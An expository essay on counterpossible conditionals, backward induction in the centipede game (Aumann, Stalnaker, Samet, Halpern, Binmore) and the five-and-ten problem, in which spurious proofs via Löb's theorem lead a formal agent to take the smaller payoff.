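N is the size of the population, r is its natural rate of growth, and K is its limit, or "carrying capacity". The equation treats N as continuous, so a population of rabbits must pass through sizes such as 40.7, which many philosophers consider impossible. The researchers explained this to 86 people with training in biology, half of whom had PhDs, and asked whether non-integer numbers of rabbits were possible in the broadest sense. The participants then judged two sentences that began "If some population of rabbits satisfied the assumptions of the logistic equation". One continued that the population would eventually equal the carrying capacity,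 and the other that it would eventually go extinct.

Of the 76 people who gave a verdict on the carrying-capacity sentence, 51 (67%) judged it true. Of the 68 who gave a verdict on the extinction sentence, 54 (79%) judged it false. Including the 16 who answered "I don't know" lowers that figure to 64%. People who explained their answers mostly referred to the mathematics. Nobody who judged a sentence true gave the impossibility of its antecedent as the reason.

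Some participants called the sentence about carrying capacity false because they thought that the population approaches K but never reaches it. They were right, since under this equation a population that starts above zero and below K gets ever closer to K but doesn't equal it at any finite time. The paper counts this belief among the mathematical mistakes to which it attributes many of the "false" answers. Because the belief is correct, it may explain why people with PhDs were more likely to call the sentence false (18 of 38 did). These answers support the paper's main claim, since these participants were also judging the conditional by what the equation implies.

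The study is weaker evidence about counterpossibles in particular. It reports the views of 69 people on non-integer rabbits, and 35 of them thought such rabbits were possible, so for them the sentences were ordinary counterfactuals. There was no significant association between these views and verdicts on extinction (p = 0.33), but a moderate difference could easily be missed with 68 answers. The participants were volunteers recruited through universities and social media, and they all answered the questions in the same order.

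The results do show that vacuism poorly describes how these biologists talk, but Williamson could accept that. McLoone and colleagues concede that the participants may have used his heuristic, but they deny that it misled them, because correct mathematical inference isn't a mistake. A vacuist can reply that the biologists correctly inferred that extinction is inconsistent with the equation, but then wrongly called the conditional false. Williamson himself has written that we can distinguish between what follows from an impossible model and what is inconsistent with it. He just doesn't think this is the difference between true and false counterpossibles.

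### A problem for the heuristic

Torza (2026), in *Does Williamson's Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?*, finds a problem within Williamson's own views. Williamson holds that a proposition is necessary if it would be true whatever were the case, and that we learn what is necessary by judging counterfactuals. The problem appears when we apply these views to the necessary truth that √2 is irrational.

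1. To judge it necessary, we must accept that √2 would be irrational whatever were the case. So we must accept "if √2 were rational, √2 would be irrational".
2. We also accept "if √2 were rational, √2 would be rational", which is trivial.
3. By the heuristic, having accepted the conditional in line 2, we reject the one in line 1.
4. So we judge that √2 is not necessarily irrational.

The same reasoning applies to every necessary truth, so people who followed the heuristic would never judge anything to be necessary, but we often do.

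Torza traces the problem to the assumption that we reject inconsistent pairs of statements under every supposition. But if we suppose that a figure is a round square, we accept both that it is round and that it is square. Torza proposes that we reject inconsistent pairs only when the supposition is consistent. We can then accept both conditionals about √2, and judging a conditional by supposing its antecedent need not lead us to the wrong verdict, even if vacuism is true.

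Indirect proofs support this proposal, because nobody who follows the proof about √2 objects that its conclusion conflicts with its supposition. But the proposal also weakens Williamson's explanation of why some counterpossibles seem false. Under Torza's rule, if a person knows that squaring the circle is impossible, accepting one conditional about Hobbes gives her no reason to reject the opposite one. If she still finds the opposite one false, a vacuist needs another explanation.

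### Comparing options

An indirect proof is sound whether or not vacuism is true, because it only needs certain conditionals to be true. Someone who chooses by comparing options also needs some conditionals to be false, such as "if I took the $5, I would get a million". It wouldn't help her if every counterpossible were false. Kocurek calls the view that they are all false "absurdism", and has found nobody who defends it.

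Vacuism doesn't prevent Ann from using counterfactuals to reason about taking the $5, since it is possible for her to take it. But if vacuism is true, a computer program that provably returns "$10" can't use ordinary counterfactuals to determine what would happen if it returned "$5".

Rejecting vacuism makes a useful comparison possible but isn't enough to make one. Berto and colleagues' theory allows an impossible world where the program returns "$5" and receives $5, and another where it returns "$5" and receives a million dollars. The comparison depends on which of these worlds is relevant, and decision theorists who look for "logical counterfactuals" are trying to find a principled way to decide.

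## Can an indirect proof show what rational players will do?

When Ann chose between the two bills, what she got depended only on which one she took. In a game, what she gets may also depend on how another player responds, so she has to judge what that player would do after a move she may never make. Game theorists have long disagreed about whether they can prove what rational players will do in such cases, and much of the dispute concerns a single game.

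### The centipede game

In the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal devised in the early 1980s, Ann and Bob take turns. The player whose turn it is either stops the game or lets it continue. In a version with four turns, the payoffs in dollars are:

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at turn 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob stops at turn 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Ann stops at turn 3 | 4 | 3 |
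| Bob stops at turn 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Nobody stops | 6 | 5 |

Both players know the table, and each cares only about their own payoff. We can solve the game by backward induction, which means working from the last move to the first and assuming a rational choice at each:

1. At turn 4, Bob would get $6 by stopping and $5 by continuing, so he would stop.
2. At turn 3, Ann would get $4 by stopping. If she continued, Bob would stop and she would get $3, so she would stop.
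3. At turn 2, Bob would get $4 by stopping. If he continued, Ann would stop and he would get $3, so he would stop.
4. At turn 1, Ann gets $2 by stopping. If she continued, Bob would stop and she would get $1, so she stops.

They leave with $2 and $1, although both would have had more if the game had lasted until turn 3.

The argument requires the players to be rational and to know about each other's rationality. In step 2, Ann relies on Bob's being rational. In step 3, Bob relies on Ann's being rational and on her knowing that he is, and step 4 adds another layer. Game theorists therefore usually assume common knowledge of rationality, meaning that all players are rational, all know it, all know that all know it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* takes this definition of common knowledge from a 1976 paper by Robert Aumann.

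The objection is that steps 1 to 3 concern turns that never come if step 4 is right. If Ann continued at turn 1, common knowledge of rationality would be false, and we would lose our reason for thinking that Bob would stop at turn 2. But Ann stops at turn 1 only because Bob would stop at turn 2. Jon Elster made much the same complaint about supposing that rational players have reached the last round.

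Part of this objection fails. An indirect proof is meant to show that the supposition conflicts with the premises, so it is no problem that "Ann continues" conflicts with common knowledge of rationality. But backward induction, as set out above, also uses claims about what Bob *would* do, and Ann's choice depends on those claims.

### A proof about turns that play reaches

Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, argued that we can avoid the issue, at least in this game, by using a proof that doesn't depend on how players would choose at turns that play never reaches. He also thought the objection itself was unsound.

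His premise is that, at the start of the game, the players have common knowledge of their *material* rationality. A player is materially rational if he chooses rationally at every turn that play actually reaches. He chooses rationally here if, when choosing, he doesn't know of another option that would give him more. The premise doesn't restrict what he would do at turns that play doesn't reach.

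Consider every situation in which the premise holds, and let L be the latest turn that play reaches in any of them. Aumann shows that L is turn 1. Here is how he rules out turn 3:

1. **Supposition:** L is turn 3. So there is a situation in which the premise holds and play reaches turn 3, but there is none in which it reaches turn 4.
2. In that situation, Bob knows from the start that play won't reach turn 4, because this follows from something that is common knowledge.
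3. Bob continued at turn 2, since otherwise play would not have reached turn 3. He knew that he was continuing, so he knew that Ann would stop at turn 3 and that he would get $3.
4. He also knew that he would get $4 by stopping at turn 2.
5. **Contradiction:** Bob chose irrationally at a turn that play reached, yet he is materially rational.
6. **Discharge:** L is not turn 3.

The same argument, with the players swapped, rules out turn 2, because Ann would have continued at turn 1 knowing that Bob would stop and leave her with $1 instead of $2. L can't be turn 4 either. Bob would stop there because $6 is more than $5, and Ann would know this, so she should have taken $4 at turn 3 instead of continuing and getting $3. So L is turn 1, which means Ann stops immediately. The proof works for a centipede game of any length.

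Aumann reasons from what happened before a turn, whereas backward induction reasons from what would happen after it. If play could get as far as turn 3 and no further, Bob should already have stopped at turn 2. We don't need to work out what Bob would do if common knowledge of rationality broke down, because under the supposition it still holds. Bob's choice to continue at turn 2 contradicts the premise, so we reject the supposition, as we did in the proof about the two bills.

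A simple situation satisfies the premise. This matters because an impossible premise would imply every conclusion, which would make the proof worthless. Suppose that Ann and Bob each plan to stop at every turn, and that this is common knowledge. Ann stops at turn 1, and she knows that continuing would give her only $1. Bob never gets a turn, so he can't make an irrational choice.

Asheim and Brunnschweiler (2022), in *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox*, attribute to Philip Reny and Cristina Bicchieri the view that common knowledge of rationality is impossible in games like this one. *Backward Induction without Common Knowledge* describes a narrower difficulty, an inconsistency that arises at some point in the game. That is compatible with Aumann's result, because the players can have common knowledge of their rationality at the start even though they could not still have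 it if Ann continued.

Aumann wrote that his proof makes it unnecessary "to use the subjunctive mood", but step 4 contains the counterfactual that Bob would get $4 by stopping. We can't call a choice irrational without comparing it with an option that the player didn't take. The comparison is easy here because stopping ends the game, so the rules alone determine what Bob would get, and he doesn't have to predict anyone's response. The counterfactual is therefore true whatever we think about Ann's rationality.

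### Why the proof does not cover other games

In most games, a player who considers another move has to predict what someone else would do next. Aumann warns that common knowledge of material rationality does not always lead to backward induction. A two-turn game in Samet's *Hypothetical Knowledge and Games with Perfect Information* (1993) shows why. Ann can stop and give both players $2, or continue and let Bob choose between $1 each and $3 each. By backward induction, Bob would choose $3 each, so Ann continues.

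But suppose it is common knowledge that Ann stops and that Bob would have chosen $1 each. Ann is rational, since $2 is more than the $1 she would have got by continuing. Bob would have made a foolish choice, but he never gets a turn, so he is materially rational too. Unlike Bob at turn 2 of the centipede game, Ann can't tell from the rules alone what she would get by continuing.

The result also depends on when we judge what a player knows. Aumann's 1998 proof uses what players know at the moment of choosing, including that play has reached their turn. If we use only what they knew at the start, the result fails even in the centipede game. His example has three turns. If Ann continues at turn 3, the game ends with $3 for her and $6 for Bob. There are three possible situations.

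| Situation | Ann's plan at turn 1 | Ann's plan at turn 3 | Bob's plan at turn 2 | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | continue | stop | continue | 4, 3 |
| B | stop | continue | continue | 2, 1 |
| C | stop | continue | stop | 2, 1 |

At the start, Ann knows whether the situation is A, but she can't tell B from C. Bob knows whether it is C, but he can't tell A from B.

If the situation is A, Bob continues at turn 2 and gets $3, although he would have got $4 by stopping. At the start, he doesn't know that continuing is a mistake, because for all he knows the situation is B, in which Ann would continue at turn 3 if play got that far, and he would get $6. But in B, Ann stops at turn 1, so if Bob gets a turn, he learns that the situation is A and that he should stop.

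If we judge the players only by what they knew at the start, they are materially rational in all three situations, and this is common knowledge. Yet they both continue in situation A. Aumann treats this as a quirk of the weaker definition, and it is a good reason to prefer the stronger one. He also explains that he gives a long formal proof of a fairly simple argument because it is easy to make mistakes in this area, as he had done more than once.

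### The theorem about all turns

*Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), Aumann's earlier and better-known paper, covers every finite game of perfect information without payoff ties. In these games, players move one at a time and know all the earlier moves. Aumann ruled out ties because a player who is indifferent between two moves could rationally make either. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) notes that it is enough to rule out ties that affect a player's choice.

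Aumann needed a stronger premise to cover all these games, common knowledge of *substantive* rationality. A player is substantively rational if she would choose rationally at every turn, whether or not play reaches it. In the two-turn game, this rules out Bob's plan to choose $1 each, so he would choose $3 each. Ann knows this, and she continues.

In the centipede game, the proof follows the original backward induction, with the required knowledge added at each step:

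1. Bob is rational at turn 4, so he plans to stop there.
2. Ann knows this and is rational at turn 3, so she plans to stop there.
3. Bob knows everything in step 2 and is rational at turn 2, so he plans to stop there.
4. Ann knows everything in step 3 and is rational at turn 1, so she stops.

The players have all this knowledge at the start, and it is about the plans they have then. Nobody has continued, so nothing has happened to make anyone doubt the others. In that sense, the objection does not apply to the theorem. But the theorem's premise now includes claims about what the players would do at turns they will not reach if their rationality is common knowledge.

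Samet (2005), in *Counterfactuals in wonderland*, makes fun of this feature of Aumann's model. A player stays on the backward induction path because she knows that if she left it, everyone would use backward induction from then on, since common knowledge of rationality would hold for the rest of the game even though her move had just violated it. Samet compares this to Humpty Dumpty in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who is certain that he won't fall off his wall and equally certain that if he did, the King's men would pick him up again in a minute.

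Samet points out that Aumann judges a player's rationality partly by what she would do in situations that everyone knows she will not face. Samet grants that Aumann is free to use "rationality" this way. The theorem is still correct, but its premise is much stronger than the ordinary assumption that both players are sensible and know that they both are.

### What Bob would think

The economist Ken Binmore, in *Rationality and Backward Induction*, objects that a rational player stays on the expected path because of what would happen if he left it. Leaving it would be irrational, and the other players would be foolish to ignore this evidence of his irrationality when planning their response. So a model of the players has to allow for irrational as well as rational behaviour.

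According to Binmore, Aumann insisted that his 1995 conclusions don't cover what players would do if they left the backward induction path. Binmore replies that if we can't say what would happen off the path, we can't say it is rational to stay on it.

In the centipede game, whether Ann should continue at turn 1 depends on how likely she thinks Bob is to continue at turn 2. Call this probability p. If he continues, she can stop at turn 3 and get $4. If he stops, she gets $1. Continuing at turn 1 is therefore worth at least 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, to her. If p is above one third, that is more than the $2 she would get by stopping. If Bob continues at turn 2, he gets $3 if Ann stops at turn 3, but he can get $6 if she continues. He should continue if he thinks she is more than one-third likely to do so at turn 3.

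Asheim and Brunnschweiler use a three-turn version with the same thresholds to explain what they call the backward induction paradox. When Ann continues at turn 1, she does something that backward induction rules out. Bob may conclude that she tends to continue and will probably do so again. If so, he should continue too. If Ann foresees this, it is rational for her to continue at turn 1.

The paradox requires Ann to have two turns. Asheim and Brunnschweiler modify the game so that a third player, Carol, moves at turn 3 and always gets the same payoff as Ann. When Ann continues, Bob now learns only about Ann. If he treats Ann's and Carol's choices as independent, he has no new reason to expect Carol to make a mistake, so he should stop, and Ann should expect him to.

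They capture this difference with a procedure that eliminates strategies in rounds. In the game with Carol, the first round eliminates continuing for Carol, who can only lose by continuing, the second eliminates it for Bob, and the third for Ann. If Ann also plays Carol's part, the procedure ends after the first round, because Bob may take Ann's first move as evidence about her next one.

So the best version of the objection has little to do with explosion. "Ann continued" gives Bob evidence about her, but it doesn't entail that he will continue or do anything else in particular. He has to decide which of his beliefs about her to revise. Concluding that she doesn't care about money would give him a reason to expect her to continue again, but concluding that her hand slipped would not. Logic doesn't determine which explanation is right, just as it couldn't determine why the other Ann had taken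 the $5.

Similar questions arise when a prisoners' dilemma is repeated. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Backward induction implies that they defect in every round if the number of rounds is fixed. Asheim and Brunnschweiler recall that Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden found this implausible in 1989, since a player might cooperate early to signal a willingness to continue. David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that such behaviour can be rational if one player might be committed to tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other's last move. This does not contradict Aumann's theorem, because players who take that possibility seriously don't have common knowledge of rationality. But it suggests we should be careful about applying the theorem to people who are only nearly certain of each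 other's rationality.

### Two readings of "would be rational"

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker reached the opposite conclusion from Aumann. In his models, players can have common knowledge of substantive rationality without following backward induction. A player is substantively rational if, at every turn, the player would choose rationally *if play reached that turn*. Both men had valid proofs, but Halpern (2000) found in *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* that they had interpreted this counterfactual differently. They disagreed about which beliefs to use to judge the player's choice.

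We can see the difference in another three-turn game, which Halpern uses.

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at turn 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob stops at turn 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ann stops at turn 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody stops | 3 | 3 |

By backward induction, both players always continue and get $3 each. But suppose it is common knowledge that Ann will stop at turn 1, Bob would stop at turn 2, and Ann would continue at turn 3. Ann's plan is rational, because she knows that if she continued, Bob would stop and she would get $1. It is less clear whether Bob's plan is rational.

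On Aumann's interpretation, we judge Bob's plan by what he knows at the start. He knows that Ann would continue at turn 3, so he knows he would get $3 by continuing and only $1 by stopping. His plan is irrational, so the players don't have common knowledge of substantive rationality.

On Stalnaker's interpretation, we judge Bob's plan by what he would believe if play reached turn 2. Ann would have just done something he had been certain she would not do. He might then no longer be sure that she would continue at turn 3, and if she stopped there he would get nothing. He would not know that continuing was better, so it would be rational for him to take $1. In that case both players are substantively rational, they have common knowledge of this, and Ann still stops at turn 1.

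In Halpern's model, Aumann's result holds if we also assume that an unexpected move doesn't change a player's beliefs about how the others will play from then on. Without that assumption, Stalnaker's result holds.

Stalnaker's interpretation seems better suited to Ann's decision, because she wants to know what Bob would choose if she continued, and his choice would depend on what he believed at turn 2. She may still be right to trust backward induction, but only if she has good reason to think that Bob would put her move down to a slip and go on trusting her. Their certainty of each other's rationality at the start doesn't give her that reason.

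Stalnaker (1996), in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*, argues that deliberation requires thinking about situations that the agent knows will never arise. A technical note in the paper explains why this is hard in models where everything the players are certain of is true. Players in such a model have no beliefs that could turn out to be wrong, so they have nothing to revise. One player can be certain that another is rational only if the other is rational in every possible situation in the model. Ann's irrationality would then be impossible in a much stronger sense than we meant when we said that she takes the larger sum.

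Binmore later moved somewhat closer to Aumann. *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2011) argues that Aumann's claim can be justified under a suitable interpretation of "knowledge". This fits Halpern's diagnosis, since the disagreement was never about whether Aumann's conclusion followed from his premises. Binmore had earlier dismissed the whole formal literature because he thought all the difficulties "lie entirely on the surface". He was right that people mostly disagreed about which model to use, but without formal models it would have been hard to notice that Aumann and Stalnaker meant different things by the same sentence.

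### Supposing that someone was irrational

Samet's 1993 paper may contain the clearest answer to the original objection. He begins by criticizing the models that Aumann and others used. Suppose that Ann stops in the two-turn game. Then Bob doesn't get a turn, so he chooses neither $1 each nor $3 each. Yet these models distinguish between a Bob who would have chosen $1 each and a Bob who would have chosen $3 each. The modeler has to stipulate which one he is, because nothing that happens in the game settles it. Reading his plan as a material conditional doesn't help, since he would then have both plans whenever he doesn't get a turn.

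Samet instead describes each situation by what the players do, what they know, and what they think they *would* know if some hypothesis were true. He calls the last of these hypothetical knowledge. If a player already considers the hypothesis possible, her hypothetical knowledge is the same as her actual knowledge. Otherwise, she considers a different state of mind that is compatible with the hypothesis. This is a version of belief revision, and Samet does not specify which state of mind she should choose.

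He then defines rationality only for turns that play reaches. A player is irrational at such a turn if she knows her move will earn her less than some amount that she thinks another move would have earned her. On this definition, common knowledge of rationality doesn't lead to backward induction. In the two-turn game, Ann can rationally stop if she thinks Bob would have chosen $1 each.

Samet derives backward induction from hypotheses about hypotheses. In the centipede game, Ann must think that if she continued, Bob would choose rationally at turn 2. She must also think that he would then think that if *he* continued, she would choose rationally at turn 3, and that she would then think the same about him at turn 4. Samet calls this condition common hypothesis of node rationality, where a node is a point where someone has to move. He proves that if it holds, the players follow backward induction.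 Only the first mover's hypotheses matter, because her hypotheses about her actual move are knowledge.

Samet also proves that, under the same condition, the players suppose that if play left the backward induction path, someone would have been irrational. Ann thinks Bob would stop at turn 2, leaving her with $1 instead of $2, so it would be irrational for her to continue. When she imagines play reaching turn 2, she therefore imagines that she has chosen irrationally and that Bob will choose rationally. When she imagines play reaching turn 3, she imagines that both of them have chosen irrationally and that she will now choose rationally.

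So the critic is right that if Ann continued, the players would not all be rational, and this is a theorem in Samet's model. But it doesn't undermine backward induction, because the argument needs only the choices from then on to be rational, which is consistent with a mistake at turn 1.

Samet proves that people could have these hypotheses, but he doesn't try to show that rational people must have them. It is easy to believe that Bob would choose sensibly after Ann made a mistake, but harder to believe that Ann would choose irrationally at turn 1 and then be completely reliable at turn 3. It is harder still in a game with a hundred turns, where she would have to make dozens of mistakes in a row before choosing correctly.

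### The theorist and the player

Much of this dispute is easier to follow if we separate the theorist, who wants to prove what Ann will do, from Ann, who has to decide what to do. Stalnaker likewise distinguishes the reasoning of the theorist who builds a model from that of the agents in it.

The theorist accepts Aumann's 1998 premise, supposes that play gets past turn 1, derives a contradiction and concludes that Ann stops. For this proof, the theorist needs to know what the players would have got by stopping earlier, but not what Bob would do if Ann surprised him by continuing.

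Ann wants to know whether continuing would bring her more than $2. She can't find out by adding "I continue" to the theorist's premises, because the combination is inconsistent and entails both that she gets $1 and that she gets $6. She has to give up at least one premise. In Samet's model, she gives up the assumption that she chooses rationally at turn 1 but still assumes that Bob chooses rationally at turn 2. In Stalnaker's model, she may also have to consider how Bob would change his mind about her.

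Ann could also go through the theorist's proof herself. If she knew the premise was true, she could correctly infer that she was going to stop. But she would then be predicting her own action, and she would not learn from this what is wrong with continuing.

This helps with something that puzzled Binmore, who accepted that an argument much like Aumann's was valid but thought that something must be wrong with it conceptually. We don't mention what Ann thinks Bob would do when we prove that she stops, yet stopping would be a mistake if she thought he was likely enough to continue. Aumann notes that his 1998 theorem still holds if we define rational players as those who maximise their expected payoff. The premise then restricts Ann's opinion of Bob indirectly. If she thought he was more than one third likely to continue, rationality would require her to continue, and the proof rules that out.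 So wherever the premise holds, she thinks the probability is at most one third.

The theorist can infer that Ann expects Bob to stop, but the proof gives Ann no reason to expect it. If she asked for one, it would not help to tell her that she and Bob have common knowledge of their rationality and that she must therefore already expect him to stop. She needs information about Bob, such as how he has played before or how he would explain a surprising move.

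The theorist can discharge the supposition that Ann continued, but Bob could not if he had seen her do it. At least one thing he was certain of at the start would then be false, and he would have to choose between a sure $4 and a gamble on what she would do next.

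## How can an agent go wrong by reasoning from an action it will not take?

A player who follows the theorist's proof learns what she will do, but not what would be wrong with doing something else. If she tries to infer what is wrong with the alternative from the fact that she won't choose it, she can end up preferring the worse option. Researchers who study artificial agents theoretically know this mistake from the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, as Ann did, and takes the $5 because of reasoning that looks sensible.

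### The argument in words

LessWrong's *5-and-10* gives a version that needs no formal logic. Ann supposes that she takes the $5. She knows that she always takes the larger sum, so she concludes that the $5 must be the larger sum and that she should take it.

Three claims conflict here: that Ann takes the $5, that she always takes the larger sum, and that $10 is more than $5. While she supposes the first, she has to set aside one of the others. She sets aside the claim that $10 is more than $5. She should instead set aside the claim about her habits, because its truth depends on what she does, while the value of the bills doesn't. A commenter on the post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* makes the same point, saying that if you take the $5, you are not a money-optimiser, even if you thought you were.

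The inference would be reasonable for a spectator. Suppose Ann has looked inside two envelopes and we haven't. If she takes the one on the left, we can conclude that it holds more money, because we are sure that she habitually takes the larger sum but don't know which envelope holds it. Ann, however, already knows which envelope holds more, and her choice will determine whether she keeps to her habit.

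By the same argument, she would have concluded that she should take the $10 if she had started by supposing that she takes it. Each option looks best when she supposes that she takes it, so this reasoning can't rank them.

Ann's mistake does not depend on explosion, and a logic without that principle would not have prevented it. Once she has set aside what the bills are worth, her remaining claims are consistent, since a rare $5 bill could be worth more than an ordinary $10 bill. They entail that the $5 is the larger sum, but they do not entail unrelated claims, such as that Queen Boudica stood twenty feet tall.

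### Two short programs

The formal version has a different fault. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use this version to illustrate the difficulties an agent faces when it is part of the world it reasons about, and its own choice is therefore a fact about that world. The agent and the world are both programs, A and U, and each can refer to the other's code. U outputs the amount the agent gets.

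**The agent, A:**

1. Spend some time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if A outputs 5, then U outputs x, and if A outputs 10, then U outputs y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If the search finds such a proof with x greater than y, output 5.
3. Otherwise, output 10.

**The world, U:**

1. If A outputs 10, output 10.
2. If A outputs 5, output 5.

The "if…then" in these sentences is the material conditional, which is true whenever its antecedent is false.

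The agent looks cautious. It takes the $5 only if it finds a proof that the $5 is better, and one would expect it to find none and settle for the $10. But if the search is long enough, the agent takes the $5, because it can prove this sentence, P:

*If A outputs 5, then U outputs 5, and if A outputs 10, then U outputs 0.*

Whether the second half of P is true depends on what the agent does. If A outputs 10, U pays $10, so the second half is false and so is P. If A outputs 5, the first half is true because U pays $5, and the second half is true because A doesn't output 10. So P is true exactly when the agent takes the $5. As *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* points out, the agent is in effect following the rule "if I can prove that I will take the $5, I'll take the $5".

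### Löb's theorem

It isn't obvious that P has a proof. To show that it does, we need a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to Peano Arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and to stronger systems. Because we can encode proofs as numbers, there is a sentence of arithmetic that is true exactly when some number encodes a proof of P. Logicians write this sentence as □P. In the form that Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives, the theorem is:

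*If Peano Arithmetic proves "□P → P", then it proves P.*

If Peano Arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove "□P → P" for every P, though people who trust arithmetic might expect it to, since whatever is provable ought to be true. When P is "0 = 1", the formula means that if "0 = 1" is provable, then 0 = 1, which amounts to the claim that arithmetic is consistent. If Peano Arithmetic proved this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that 0 = 1. This special case is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

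The proof of Löb's theorem relies on a sentence that refers to itself. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, gives a version that keeps track of how long each proof is. If we ignore the lengths and assume that arithmetic proves "□P → P", it goes roughly as follows:

1. Construct a sentence S that is provably equivalent to "if S is provable, then P".
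2. **Supposition:** S is provable.
3. Then "if S is provable, then P" is provable too. So is "S is provable", because arithmetic can verify the proof of S.
4. Putting these together, P is provable. By our assumption, it follows that P.
5. **Discharge:** if S is provable, then P.
6. Line 5 is equivalent to S, so we have proved S.
7. So S is provable, and by line 5, P.

This has the same opening as an indirect proof, but the supposition in line 2 turns out to be true.

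### Why the agent takes the $5

We can now prove P by showing that P would be true if it were provable. For now, we assume that the agent's search is long enough to find any proof we need.

1. **Supposition:** P is provable.
2. Then the agent's search finds a proof with x greater than y, so A outputs 5.
3. So U outputs 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. A doesn't output 10. So the second half of P, "if A outputs 10, then U outputs 0", is true **because its antecedent is false**.
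5. So P.
6. **Discharge:** if P is provable, then P.
7. Lines 1 to 6 use only the code of A and U, so arithmetic can prove line 6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
8. So the search finds a proof, and the agent takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of P a spurious proof. It is valid and its conclusion is true, but it links taking the $10 to a payoff of $0 only because the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent rejects the $10 because it can prove that taking it yields $0, and it can prove this because it rejects the $10. They admit that this sounds circular, but Löb's theorem makes it legitimate.

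The agent's conclusions are also consistent. It can prove "if A outputs 10, then U outputs 10" directly from the code of U, and it can also prove "if A outputs 10, then U outputs 0". The two statements would conflict only if A did output 10, and together they entail that it doesn't. Anyone who checked every theorem the agent had proved would find no error.

More thinking doesn't help, because a longer search only adds truths that are compatible with P. The longer search causes the problem, since an agent that gives up before it finds a spurious proof takes the $10 by default. Experience doesn't help either, because the agent gets the $5 it predicted and never takes the $10, so it never sees what the $10 would have brought.

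People also make absurd predictions about actions they won't take. Someone who is sure she will take the $10 may think she would have to be blind to take the $5. Demski and Garrabrant consider this harmless because she still correctly thinks the $5 is worse. But their agent makes its absurd prediction about the better option, so it can't discover that it should switch.

### Can the agent prove that it would act on the proof?

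*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* challenges line 2 of this argument, the step from "P is provable" to "A outputs 5". The post first considers an agent that stops at the first proof it finds comparing the two bills and takes whichever bill that proof favours. This agent might find a proof that favours the $10 before it finds a proof of P. It could rule that out only by proving that its own proof system never yields conflicting results, which it can't do. Line 2 is correct for an agent that looks only for a proof of P, but the post treats this result as uninteresting because the designer has more or less forced the agent to take the $5.

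The agent in *Embedded Agency* instead takes the $5 if it finds any proof with x greater than y. Three of the nine sentences it might prove meet this condition. The agent takes the $10 only if it completes the search without finding such a proof, so a proof with y greater than x neither stops the search nor affects the output. Since no earlier proof can interfere, both the agent and a reader can confirm line 2 by reading the code.

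The same rule explains why we can't use Löb's theorem to prove that the agent takes the $10. Eigil Rischel raised this puzzle in the comments on abramdemski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), an earlier presentation of the same material. Let Q be the opposite sentence, "if A outputs 5, then U outputs 0, and if A outputs 10, then U outputs 10". If Q is provable, it seems the agent should take the $10, which would make Q true. Then Q would be provable as well as P, and arithmetic would be inconsistent. Rischel found the mistake after another reader replied. The agent takes the $5 if a certain proof exists, but takes the $10 only if certain proofs *don't* exist. A proof of Q rules those out only if arithmetic is consistent, and arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

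So the objection fails against this code, although the post is right that the agent is lopsided. Demski and Garrabrant concede that they "slightly cheated" by making the $10 the default. Another reader, Ian Televan, argued that taking the $5 isn't a mistake, because the program was never written to maximise anything. Demski answered that a programmer who hadn't heard of spurious proofs might write such code by accident, and that someone had once seriously proposed something similar.

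The bias can also come from a separate program that supplies the agent's proofs. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (cousin_it, 2012) describes an agent that will act on any valid proof that some action is best. Action 1 brings $5 and anything else brings $10, but the program searches only for a proof that action 1 brings $5 and anything else brings at most $5. If it finds one, the agent takes action 1, which makes the statement true. So by Löb's theorem there is such a proof, and the agent gets $5. Although the agent rejects invalid proofs, whoever designs the search can still influence its choice. One commenter called this "motivated skepticism", since the search ignores the natural proof that action 1 is worse.

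The objection is stronger against an agent that acts on the first proof it finds in either direction, because its choice then depends on the order of its search. If it tries short proofs first, it will take the $10 in our example, because it can read both payments straight from the code of U. But suppose U does a long calculation before it pays out the $10. A natural proof has to follow the calculation to the end, while a spurious proof can skip it, because what U does in a case that never arises doesn't matter. Both *Embedded Agency* and cousin_it's post warn that the spurious proof may then be shorter. The spurious proof may even lead to the right action. If the long calculation ended in a payment of $0, the agent would be right to take the $5, but it might do so without finding out the result of the calculation.

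Neither source shows that an agent that tries short proofs first will make this mistake. The spurious proof has to establish that the agent would act on it. For this agent, that means showing that no rival proof comes earlier, which might take a long proof. A commenter asked in 2012 whether some world could force such an agent into the error, and cousin_it didn't know. Another commenter proposed several constructions, and cousin_it raised doubts about most of them, once because ruling out earlier proofs might take too long a proof.

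### A search that has to stop

The agent must stop searching at some point, or it would never take either bill. Löb's theorem guarantees that P has a proof, but the proof might be too long for the agent to find. Line 2 has a similar gap, because the agent finds only what is provable within its limit.

Critch's version of the theorem fills both gaps. Let P(k) be the sentence P for an agent that checks every proof of up to k symbols. We can prove from the agent's code, for all k at once, that if P(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, then P(k) is true. The theorem then implies, given some conditions on how efficiently the system encodes proofs, that P(k) is provable for every k above some threshold. The general proof has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular agent adds little more than the symbols needed to write down k. A limit of one million takes 20 digits in binary. So the proof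 fits easily within the limit when k is large enough.

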